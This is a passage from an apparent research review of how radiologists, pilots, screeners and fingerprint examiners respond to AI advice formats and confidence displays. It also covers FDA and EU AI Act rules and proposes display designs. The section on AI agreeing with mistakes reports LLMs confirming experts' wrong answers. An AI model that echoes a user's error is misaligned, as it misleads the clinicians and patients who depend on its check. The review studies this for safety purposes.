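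Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct an LLM's mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the plain answer, 28 times out of 92 (30%) compared with 34 out of 120 (28%). These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

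The whole 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasons over the plain answer came from GPT-4 giving more correct advice and radiologists following it more often. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasons and 15 with the plain answer. Radiologists followed about 92% of its correct diagnoses with step-by-step reasons and 89% with the plain answer. The one extra correct case could account for more than half of the advantage.

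Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasons still did better than the plain answer (p = 0.016) and the list (p < 0.001). But the advantage over the list disappeared in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all formats. The reported percentages suggest there were only eight such cases. On these, radiologists got 77.6% right without AI, 89.6% with the plain answer, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 95.8% with the list. GPT-4 was presumably right on nearly all eight, given how accurate the radiologists were with its help, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the formats perform when the AI is wrong.

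Another check adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience. The paper reports that, after this adjustment, step-by-step reasons were no longer clearly better than the plain answer (p = 0.081) or the list (p = 0.325). These p-values may instead come from comparing the plain answer and the list with no AI, because the paper describes the first result in two different ways.

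### Why did the list mislead radiologists?

Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses followed a wrong first diagnosis at least 63% of the time, roughly twice as often as those in the other groups followed wrong advice. In principle, a list should make a doctor less likely to settle on one wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so a doctor stops thinking of others.

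This can't be the whole explanation, because the right diagnosis was often on the list, first in 13 cases and second in three more. It was never third, fourth or fifth, so those entries only gave the radiologists more to read. Perhaps they treated the top entry as the answer and the rest as background. Spitzer's list ranked the diagnoses but, unlike the probabilities Tschandl's doctors saw, didn't show how close they were in likelihood.

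The list may also have done poorly because of the particular mistakes it contained. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and the patients affected were not all the same across formats, so a few especially believable errors could have raised the figures for the list. The radiologists gave no answer before they saw the advice, and some would probably have made the same mistakes unaided.

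### When good reasons support a wrong answer

An LLM's reasons can be persuasive or weak even within one format. Jiyoung Song, Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied this difference in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI or PET images, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. They worked first without AI and then with one of two LLMs, assigned at random, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. GPT-5, which was given a radiologist's written description of the images, was right on 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which was given the images themselves, was right on 27%.

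The researchers reported their results as odds ratios, which multiply the odds of an outcome rather than its probability. The last column below shows what a 50% probability would become with each ratio applied.

| Higher value of | Outcome | Odds ratio | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's confidence | Successful interaction | 3.82 | 79% |
| Reader's expertise | Successful interaction | 2.06 | 67% |
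| Quality of the LLM's reasons | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 | 44% |
| Quality of the LLM's reasons | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 63% |
| Reader's expertise | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 35% |
| Reader's own confidence | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 44% |

Readers were more likely to accept the LLM's suggestion when its reasons were better, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Most of these ratios are for one step on a scale, so their sizes depend on how large a step is. If 1.71 is the ratio for one point on the researchers' five-point scale for the quality of reasons, moving from 2 to 5 would multiply the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by five.

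In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The LLM wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma, with reasons that scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers who saw them accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers at first misdiagnosed a diabetic man's lung infection. The LLM named the right fungus, with reasons that scored 5 out of 5, and all five readers then chose the correct diagnosis.

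It is harder to tell whether the quality of the reasons caused these decisions. According to RT Medical, the researchers randomised the model, but its confidence and reasons seem to have been whatever it produced for each case. A mistake with good reasons is likely to be plausible, so readers might have made it on their own. As in Rezaeian's study, the difficulty of the cases could also explain the link between the LLM's confidence and success, since on easy cases the LLM may be more confident and readers more often right. Researchers could measure the effect of persuasive writing by randomly assigning readers to see strong or weak reasons for the same wrong diagnosis.

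A warm tone might persuade people in the same way as a good argument. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, agree with critics of their empathic clinical AI that empathic communication could make inaccurate advice harder to reject. Their study compared ways of delivering explanations but did not measure whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

### Can expertise protect against a persuasive mistake?

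In Song's study, readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much larger difference among 20 radiology residents. Advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those of early-stage residents (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30). Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents.

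Expertise probably helps because an expert can compare the stated reasons with the image. For example, if the AI's reason for diagnosing a tumour is a sharp margin, a specialist can check whether the margin is sharp. But experience doesn't fully protect against wrong suggestions, which also misled the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

People may also judge an explanation by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players. In part of the game, teams first answered a question on their own, then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface, even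 though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

When a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide who was right worked about as well as guessing. In one example, one AI made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. The explanation at least gave the team a calculation to check.

### When the AI agrees with a mistake

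An LLM can also mislead experts by agreeing with them. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, said that LLMs mostly reduced their uncertainty by confirming what they already thought. One described a possible "false sense of security" when the AI's suggestion matched their own. Among Gor's quiz players, when one of the two AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct AI answer 64.5% of the time.

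Agreement is even weaker evidence when the LLM works from the expert's own description. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports an experiment in which 12 readers described 40 brain MRI scans in writing and gave their three most likely diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on the written descriptions, which the researchers also gave to two other LLMs. The three models were right about 79% to 84% of the time with neuroradiologists' descriptions, but just over 70% of the time with radiology residents' descriptions.

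The readers who most needed help therefore got less accurate advice, although they still gained more from it than the experts did. If a reader overlooks a lesion, it will be missing from the description, and the LLM can write a coherent argument for a diagnosis that doesn't account for the lesion. A reader who takes this as a second opinion is counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal's study seem to have done with probabilities.

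## How do pilots, security screeners and forensic experts respond to displayed confidence?

Few of the medical experiments showed one group of experts an AI's advice with its confidence for each case and a separate group the same advice alone. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, made this comparison with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. Other researchers have tested how volunteers respond to graded alarms and how airport screeners respond to misplaced marks.

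### Confidence that changes during a flight

Ice can make either the wing or the tail of an aircraft stall, and the two call for largely opposite actions, so a pilot who responds to the wrong one can make things worse. Pilots have little information to help them tell which is happening. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing a "smart icing system", explained that the sensors then in use detected ice but not its effect on the aircraft. Pilots also find it hard to sense changes in the aircraft's performance and control.

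McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 pilots a neural network-based decision aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 had a display showing the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. The last result is surprising, because McGuirl and Sarter had told the other group how reliable the aid was. Seeing the confidence change evidently helped more than knowing the aid's overall reliability.

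Practice can't explain the difference, since separate groups used the two displays. But the number of stalls doesn't directly measure reliance. A pilot could avoid a stall by rejecting wrong advice, by following right advice sooner, or by recovering quickly from a mistake. The reversals are the best sign that the display helped pilots correct a wrong decision. Showing the trend in confidence may be especially useful for this, because a pilot who has acted on the aid's advice and then sees its confidence fall has a reason to reconsider.

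### Describing the problem or giving an order

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an earlier experiment on the form of the advice. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a status display, which described the icing, nine had a command display, which showed them what to do about it, and nine had no aid.

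Pilots handled icing better with either the status or the command display than without an aid when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots without an aid, and the harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work, such as medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

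This is probably because a pilot who sees a status display still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display suggests. A pilot can follow a command without that step. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only nine pilots.

Radiology software both describes findings ("possible nodule in the right lung") and gives commands ("recommend CT"). A BI-RADS category falls between the two because each level of suspicion usually leads to a particular action. If the pilots' result applies to radiologists, a wrong category could do more harm than a wrong description of the same lesion.

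### Alarms with more than two levels

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm has at least one more level, such as an amber "warning" for weak signals and a red "alarm" for strong ones. It is meant to reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who get many false alarms stop responding to all alarms.

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on only four people, who had to do a tracking task while checking four numbers for a possible signal. They reported that the alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to the mental load.

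In a later experiment, 60 volunteers with an average age of 27 ordered chemicals and repaired faulty containers in a simulated chemical plant. Half had an ordinary alarm. The other half had one that divided the same alerts into 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, most of them false. Some volunteers in each half could check a container before deciding, by opening a picture and counting the marks on it.

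| | Ordinary alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check available: repaired the container | About two-thirds | 99% | 31% |
| Check available: repaired without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Check available: checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When the volunteers had no way to check the alarms, their reliance on the levels was close to calibrated. They obeyed nearly every red alarm, ignored most amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions than people with the ordinary alarm.

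When they could check, the two groups made about the same number of wrong decisions, because the picture always showed the correct answer. The volunteers with the graded alarm still got more of their other work done, since they could skip some checks. A radiologist's situation is somewhere between these conditions. The scan is always available, but looking at a faint shadow often doesn't reveal whether it is cancer. For findings that are easy to confirm, a graded mark might therefore save time without making the radiologist more accurate.

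Graded alerts don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no such benefit from graded cockpit alerts about nearby aircraft. The alert levels depended on the distance between the aircraft, so a higher level may have signalled urgency more than likelihood.

### Would a stricter alarm do better?

If people respond well to strong alarms and ignore weak ones, a designer could remove the weak ones. Another experiment in the same simulated plant tested this with 59 students, who couldn't check the containers. Of the containers, 30% were faulty.

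Each student used one of four systems. One was a sensitive ordinary alarm, which was right 43% of the time. Two others divided that alarm's alerts into two or three levels. The fourth was an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold, which was right 69% of the time but missed more faulty containers.

Students with the strict alarm missed the fewest faulty containers and had the highest d′. The alarms' settings help explain this. They imply that the sensitive alarm went off for about 29 of the 30 faulty containers and about 38 good ones, while the strict alarm went off for about 22 faulty containers and 10 good ones. A student who obeyed every strict alarm would repair about 22 faulty containers. A student who distrusted the sensitive alarm and responded to a random 43% of its alerts, to match the share that were correct, would repair only about 12.

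All the students with the strict alarm had the same number of misses and the same number of false alarms, as they would if they had all obeyed it. Most students with the sensitive alarm responded to some alerts and ignored others, although nothing showed them which alerts were correct.

Three alert levels also gave a higher d′ than the sensitive ordinary alarm, but two levels did not clearly do so. More detail didn't lead to more varied behaviour. Ten of the 14 students with three alert levels ignored most of the weakest warnings, and half of the group treated the middle level much like the top one. They in effect used the graded display as a simple one with a stricter threshold.

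This is an argument against marking every weak signal in image reading, but it holds only if people can't check the marks. Radiologists can reject a false mark by looking at it, so a sensitive threshold does less harm, and a stricter one would leave more cancers unmarked.

### When more levels made things worse

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared two-level and four-level displays of AI advice about baggage. Eighteen graduate students in Beijing took part, six at each level of AI accuracy (70%, 80% and 90%). Each student used both displays, in varying order, and had nine seconds per bag. In both displays, a red rectangle also marked any item the AI had detected.

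With an AI that was right 90% of the time, Zhou's settings gave these messages for every 100 bags:

| Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Bags without one | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels: "Danger" | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Two levels: "Safe" | 3 | 63 | 5% |
| Four levels: "Danger" | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Four levels: "Warning" | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Four levels: "Possible safe" | 2 | 7 | 22% |
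| Four levels: "Safe" | 1 | 56 | 2% |

The students did worse with the four-level display (p = 0.003), even though it gave more information. Their average d′ was 1.87, compared with about 2.8 with the two-level display. The AI alone had a d′ of 2.56, so students using the four-level display could have done better on average by treating every "Danger" and "Warning" as a forbidden item and letting the other bags through. With the less accurate AIs, the two displays did not clearly differ.

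The uncertain messages are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Only 16 of the 100 bags had one, and the students would have had to misjudge about a dozen of those to lower d′ to 1.87. They probably also overruled the AI on some bags where it was confident. Perhaps the words "Warning" and "Possible safe" made the whole system seem less certain.

The result comes from six people, so it may not replicate, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that showing more of an AI's uncertainty is always harmless. Students who worked with the 70% AI told Zhou they wanted more information from it, even if that slowed them down. The trust ratings give little support for matching the display to the AI's accuracy, because only one of 15 comparisons between displays was statistically significant.

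### Marking the item or flagging the bag

A baggage-screening system can mark a suspicious place (a direct cue) or flag the whole bag (an indirect cue). *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005) used a green circle around the possible target as the direct cue and a green border around the whole image as the indirect one.

People relied on the aid more appropriately when it drew a circle than when it drew a border. A more reliable aid also improved their performance when it drew circles, but made little difference when it drew borders. This makes sense, because a more reliable aid can't help much if the person sees only a border and then fails to find the item.

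Goh then took the aid away. People who had used it did better on their own than a control group that had never had it, and those who had used the more reliable circles did best. They had spent longer looking at the targets, which may have taught them what forbidden items look like. This is some evidence that highlights don't always weaken a person's own skill, but Goh tested people soon after they had learned the task, and a radiologist who uses software for years could still lose practice in searching.

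Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, found the same advantage for direct cues in a study of 140 participants, where those given direct cues detected more and responded faster. Letting some participants choose between direct cues, indirect cues and no cues brought no benefit. They picked the display they liked and did not adapt it to the task. The radiologists in Thailand who asked for heat maps they could switch on and off might do the same.

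### When the frame is in the wrong place

A direct cue can mark a harmless item in a bag that has a weapon somewhere else, an error that an indirect cue can't make. In an experiment by Goh and two colleagues, students looked for knives in greyscale X-ray images. Correct marks helped them, but they missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place.

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 professional screeners from an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds per image to look for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything that might be a bomb. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 mistakes. The researchers varied where the mistakes fell.

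| Group | Correct frames on bombs | Frames on harmless bags | Frames in bags with a gun or knife elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 48 | 32 | 0 |
| Both kinds of mistake | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| Misplaced frames only | 48 | 0 | 32 |

Screeners missed more knives when the detector put a frame in the wrong place, even though the researchers had told them this could happen and they had practised on 66 images with feedback. The effect appeared for knives, which are harder to spot on an X-ray image than guns.

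In the group with only misplaced frames, every framed bag contained something forbidden, so a screener who stopped all of them would have caught those knives without seeing any. Following the detector too closely therefore doesn't explain the extra misses. Screeners probably looked inside the frame, correctly decided that the framed item wasn't a bomb, and passed the bag without searching the rest of it properly. A study that counted only how often screeners rejected false marks would have recorded this as good judgement.

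The same thing could happen with medical software that looks for one disease. Suppose a program for lung nodules puts a box around a harmless vessel, and the patient also has a small rib fracture. The radiologist may spend the available time on the vessel, dismiss it, and miss the fracture. Missing the fracture would not be an error by the program, because it was not designed to look for one. This result probably applies to medicine better than any other from outside the field, because it comes from working professionals who search X-ray images under time pressure.

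Huegli and colleagues suggest giving screeners clear instructions, or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second search. The second option takes the decision about the frame away from the screener, but it is expensive because modern detectors raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags.

### A ranked list of fingerprints

Software compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a database and gives the examiner a list of the most similar candidates, with the best match at the top. Even without a score, the examiner can see from the order which candidates the software ranked higher.

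In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the order of a candidate list affects working examiners. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 candidates as part of their normal casework and varied the position of the true match. Examiners were more likely to falsely identify candidates near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The position of the true match also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive.

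In real cases, it is reasonable for examiners to give the order some weight, because the true match usually appears near the top. The researchers had removed this link between position and the true match, so the experiment shows that examiners give weight to the order, but not whether they give it too much weight in everyday work. Still, examiners are supposed to compare the ridges of two prints, which don't change with a candidate's position on the list. A false identification can put an innocent person under suspicion.

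The order may have a similar effect in lists of diagnoses, such as the one that misled radiologists in Spitzer's experiment.

### How far do these results apply to scans?

McGuirl and Sarter's finding about reversed decisions doesn't carry over well to radiology, because radiologists don't get the quick feedback that pilots can get. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can notice within moments that the aircraft isn't recovering, but a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a nodule sees nothing change. The separate finding that pilots were better at judging the aid's accuracy might carry over.

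Before the main test, the volunteers in the chemical plant also practiced on 60 or 100 containers and heard a sound after every mistake, so they could learn how often each kind of alert was correct. Part of the advantage of graded alarms may come from this training, and a hospital that installed the same display without similar training might benefit less.

Security screeners and radiologists work under fairly similar time pressure. Huegli's screeners had up to 15 seconds per bag, while the radiologists in the eye-tracking study of mammograms took about 30 seconds per case. Both groups search quickly through many images, most of which contain nothing dangerous. Pilots approaching a runway are less comparable because they also have to keep flying the aircraft.

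How people should respond to a graded alarm depends most on how common targets are. In the chemical plant, 30 of every 100 containers were faulty, and 14 of the 16 red alarms were correct. If the same system read mammograms from 1,000 women, 6 of whom had cancer, it would raise about 31 red alarms, and only about 3 would be correct. Fewer than 1% of its amber warnings would be correct. Obeying 99% of the red alarms was sensible in the plant, but in breast screening it would mean recalling about ten women for every cancer found.

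Airports partly make up for the rarity of real threats with software that inserts stored images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. A radiologist's worklist normally has no such added cases. The levels would still be informative there, since a woman with a red alarm would be about 15 times as likely to have cancer as one with an amber warning. But a radiologist who had learned that "alarm" means a real problem nine times out of ten would be wrong about most of the women it flagged.

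## How should AI confidence be displayed to experts?

Regulators and professional societies give detailed advice on what experts should be able to learn about an AI system, but much less on whether the screen should show a mark, a number or a category. Manufacturers and hospitals have to work that out mostly from the experiments.

### Advice from radiologists and interface designers

In a 2024 statement for five radiology societies, Brady and colleagues don't recommend a display format, but they warn that automation bias may get worse when radiologists are tired or departments are short-staffed. They also warn that a growing number of complex interfaces could make AI tools less useful and less welcome to radiologists.

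Hospitals buy software from several companies, which may set different confidence thresholds for marking a finding. A radiologist who uses two products then has to remember what an image with no marks means in each, and neither company can fix this alone.

Brady and colleagues add that an AI whose workings are hard to explain may need stronger evidence that it performs well, including tests in real clinical settings. This is sensible, because an explanation may not protect doctors from a bad model. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not reduce the harm.

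Guidelines for ordinary software give more detail about format. Apple advises developers to express confidence in terms people already understand, preferably as a suggested action such as "a good time to buy", and to show numbers where people expect them, as in a weather forecast. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) recommends telling users when a prediction is uncertain or based on incomplete data, which it says reduces the risk of overreliance.

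This advice suits consumer decisions, such as buying a plane ticket, better than expert ones, such as reading a scan. Pilots with inaccurate information did worst when the display gave them instructions. Wrong BI-RADS categories misled even very experienced radiologists, who were familiar with the scale. Showing uncertainty helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study but made some of the students in Zhou's study worse at screening baggage.

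### What does the FDA regulate?

A US law of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions. To qualify, the software must:

- not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram
- work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines
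- support a health professional's decision without directing it
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

Software that analyzes scans does not meet the first condition, no matter how it displays its results. The examples below come from the guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in full.

| What the software uses | What it shows | How the FDA treats it |
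|---|---|---|
| A medical image | Highlighted abnormalities and their severity | Medical device |
| A medical image | A ranked list of possible diagnoses | Medical device |
| A radiologist's written findings | A draft summary with one diagnosis based on guidelines | No enforcement, if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of future heart problems | No enforcement, on the same condition |
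| The same information | Risk of heart problems in the next 24 hours | Medical device |
| A patient's record and treatment guidelines | A list of treatment options | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |

The law sets the rule on images, and the FDA adds only that it has regulated such products for many years. One practical reason for the distinction could be that a doctor can check a recommendation against the guideline and blood test behind it, but can't trace how a model calculated a score from an image.

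Under this distinction, an LLM that suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings might escape enforcement if it draws on accepted sources and the radiologist finalises the text, but one that suggests the same diagnosis from the image would be a medical device. Yet the LLM that reads only the written findings is the weaker check, because it can't notice what the radiologist left out.

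### What changed in 2026?

The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about numbers and single answers. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency treated a risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which disqualified the software from the exclusion. The agency also said that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list of options.

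Critics objected that the FDA's earlier position on single recommendations forced developers to invent choices even where clinical guidelines clearly supported one answer, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). In the 2026 version, the FDA still says that a single specific recommendation fails the third condition. However, it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also dropped its statements about risk scores and about lists being safer.

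The experiments give little reason to think the change in guidance on lists was a mistake. Radiologists followed GPT-4's mistakes about twice as often when they saw a list of five diagnoses as when they saw a single answer. That result is based on only a few GPT-4 errors, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the 2022 guidance.

The FDA still warns that urgent decisions increase automation bias because users have too little time to consider other information. Two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency now considers time pressure only when deciding whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. This is why the agency treats a long-term heart risk and a 24-hour heart risk differently, although both could appear on the screen as the same percentage.

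The agency also added advice to avoid information overload by presenting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available as appropriate. Tang's finding that radiologists improved only with the simplest display fits this advice, although they had just 25 seconds per image.

### Rules for software that reads images

Manufacturers of image-reading software have to look elsewhere for advice on its display. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe who will interpret the output, how it fits into the clinical workflow, how much the device automates compared with current practice, and which parts of the display users can change, such as overlays they can switch on and off. The FDA defines transparency as making important information accessible and understandable, so it treats a device's usability as part of its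 transparency.

Henry and Forton (2026), who advise manufacturers on designing for users, say the draft also covers user interface design, the risks of misuse and validation testing. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of guidances it plans to publish.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including LLMs. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by what the device does and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Under this proposal, the FDA would judge a bare risk score differently from a strongly worded recommendation to act, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This distinction is similar to the one between status and command displays, which Sarter and Schroeder tested on pilots. The discussion paper does not commit the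 FDA to any approach.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on the output), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

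The Article lets the manufacturer choose the display format, but a warning about automation bias would be a weak way to comply. Huegli's airport screeners knew about misplaced frames, but the frames still made them miss knives.

### Say what the number means

A display should name the quantity beside the number and use the same quantity for every result. Two nodules labeled "chance of cancer: 6%" and "chance of cancer: 38%" are easy to compare. If the same nodules are labeled "benign, 94%" and "malignant, 38%", the more dangerous one has the smaller number. A manufacturer shouldn't print a percent sign after a score it hasn't checked against the frequency of disease.

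The support for this is mostly arithmetic, because none of the experiments described here gave one group of experts the chance of disease and another the chance that the AI was right. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities of disease and on average did no better than without them. A clear label therefore won't be enough if radiologists don't know how to combine the number with their own reading.

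A drawback of showing correct probabilities is that they can look too small. In breast screening, a positive result might mean a 5% chance of cancer, which a radiologist could dismiss as unlikely. Showing the average risk beside it would help, since 5% is more than eight times the 0.6% risk of the average woman screened.

### Check the number on local patients

Before relying on an AI's confidence scores, hospitals should compare them with how often disease occurs in their own patients, and they should check again when the scanners, software or patient population changes. The strongest support for this is again a calculation, the earlier example in which a score of 62% would mean only about a 1% chance of disease in a screening clinic. Brady and colleagues also recommend testing accuracy on the target population and monitoring it afterwards, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probabilities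 are right.

Few hospitals have enough cases to do this alone. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would see about 120 cancers. If 12 of them were among 240 women with similar scores, the observed frequency would be 5%, but the true frequency could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. Several clinics could pool their results, or the manufacturer could show broad risk bands instead of exact percentages.

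Correcting the score may also require the regulator's permission. The FDA lets manufacturers seek advance approval for a plan of future changes, so they don't need a new submission for each one. Such a plan could in principle cover recalibration for different populations.

### Show how far a finding is above the threshold

Software that marks findings above a threshold should also show how strong each one is, for example by colouring its outline. In the experiments by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe, this worked better than yes-or-no marks, and it didn't add weak marks to the image.

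The evidence for showing more levels of confidence comes from untrained observers, and the baggage experiment showed that more levels can also do harm. A manufacturer could start with two or three levels and add more only if experts would do something different at each one. For example, a radiologist might recall every patient whose scan has a strong mark and re-examine the scans with weak ones. If the radiologist would treat "moderate" and "high" the same way, separating the two only adds to what they have to interpret.

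The radiologist also needs to know where the threshold is and how often the software is wrong at that setting. This information is the same for every image, so it could be one click away, as the FDA's advice on overload suggests. If radiologists could each move the threshold, they could account for a patient's family history, but a mark would then mean something different to each colleague. A hospital could avoid this by choosing one setting for everyone and testing it.

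### Don't call an unmarked image normal

When software finds nothing, the screen should list the findings the software checks for, rather than imply that the patient is healthy. A chest program could display "No nodule above the threshold; fractures not assessed". This matters because experts can miss more abnormalities when software leaves them unmarked, as the NHS readers did in Taib's study.

That result supports the concern more than the remedy, since no experiment described here has tested such a message on experts. In the closest evidence, Patterson and Kunar's untrained participants missed more cancers when every image carried a message than when only flagged images did. A carefully worded message on every unflagged image might have the same effect, or readers might stop noticing it. But it would at least tell a radiologist new to the program that the program can't detect fractures.

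Some radiologists want AI to filter out normal images so that they can concentrate on difficult ones, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. They would lose most of that benefit if they had to read every unmarked image as though the AI had not seen it. A department that wants to save time this way should measure how many abnormalities it will miss, and not let radiologists assume from a blank screen that it will miss none.

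The review cites a simulation in which putting suspicious scans at the top of the worklist cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes. However, the longest waits could increase unless the hospital added a safeguard, because a patient whose collapsed lung the AI missed would go to the back of the queue. The radiologist would then see an image without a mark.

### Put the location and the strength together

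For finding abnormalities, the evidence best supports marking each suspected abnormality and showing how confident the AI is in it. In Hong's study, for example, trainees detected more of the abnormal radiographs with an outline, a number and a heat map together than with any other display tested.

Showing all three elements at once makes the screen busier, which tired Hong's trainees and didn't help Tang's radiologists. A coloured outline with the exact number available on request would be simpler, but it would need to be tested separately.

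Showing where a lesion is helps less when experts have to decide what it is. In Tschandl's study, doctors did best when they saw a probability for each possible diagnosis. Whether experts are finding a lesion or diagnosing it, the display should also help them when the AI is wrong, and there is no reliable evidence that adding a box to mark the location makes them reject wrong advice.

### Let the expert read first

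When a case isn't urgent, experts should usually complete a first reading before they see the AI's result. The most realistic evidence for this comes from a breast-screening programme described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. If they agreed not to recall the woman but the AI flagged the mammogram as suspicious, another reader made the final decision. The programme detected 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls.

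If the first two readers didn't know the AI would follow, it couldn't have made them less careful, but in routine use they probably would know and might take less care. The study also compared this arrangement with using no AI, not with showing the AI's result from the start. Interactive CAD and Kunar's second experiment compare timing more directly, but interactive CAD also changed other features of the display, and Kunar's participants were not experts.

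Having experts answer before they see the AI's advice does little to protect them when that advice is wrong. In Pesapane's experiment, a wrong category from the AI misled radiologists almost as often when they had already given the right answer as when they saw the category first. People can also keep a wrong first answer, as Kunar's participants may have done.

The other drawback is that every case may need a second look, which takes time. A hospital could reduce the number of second looks by having software compare the radiologist's finished report with the AI's findings and raise an alert only when they differ. False alerts would still interrupt the radiologist, so the AI would have to be accurate enough for most disagreements to be worth checking.

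Trainees have another reason to read the image before they see an AI alert. If the alert has already identified a bleed or a collapsed lung, they lose some of the practice they need in searching images without help. When a patient may be having a stroke, the department should still show the alert immediately.

### How to test a display

A manufacturer or hospital should compare displays using the same images and AI results, changing only the format. The test should use mistakes the AI really made, because planted mistakes can contain clues that real ones don't.

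One way to prevent practice from favouring a display is to rotate the formats across groups of readers. With 200 cases and four conditions, the plan could look like this:

| Readers | Cases 1–50 | Cases 51–100 | Cases 101–150 | Cases 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No AI | Mark | Mark and number | Category |
| Group 2 | Mark | Mark and number | Category | No AI |
| Group 3 | Mark and number | Category | No AI | Mark |
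| Group 4 | Category | No AI | Mark | Mark and number |

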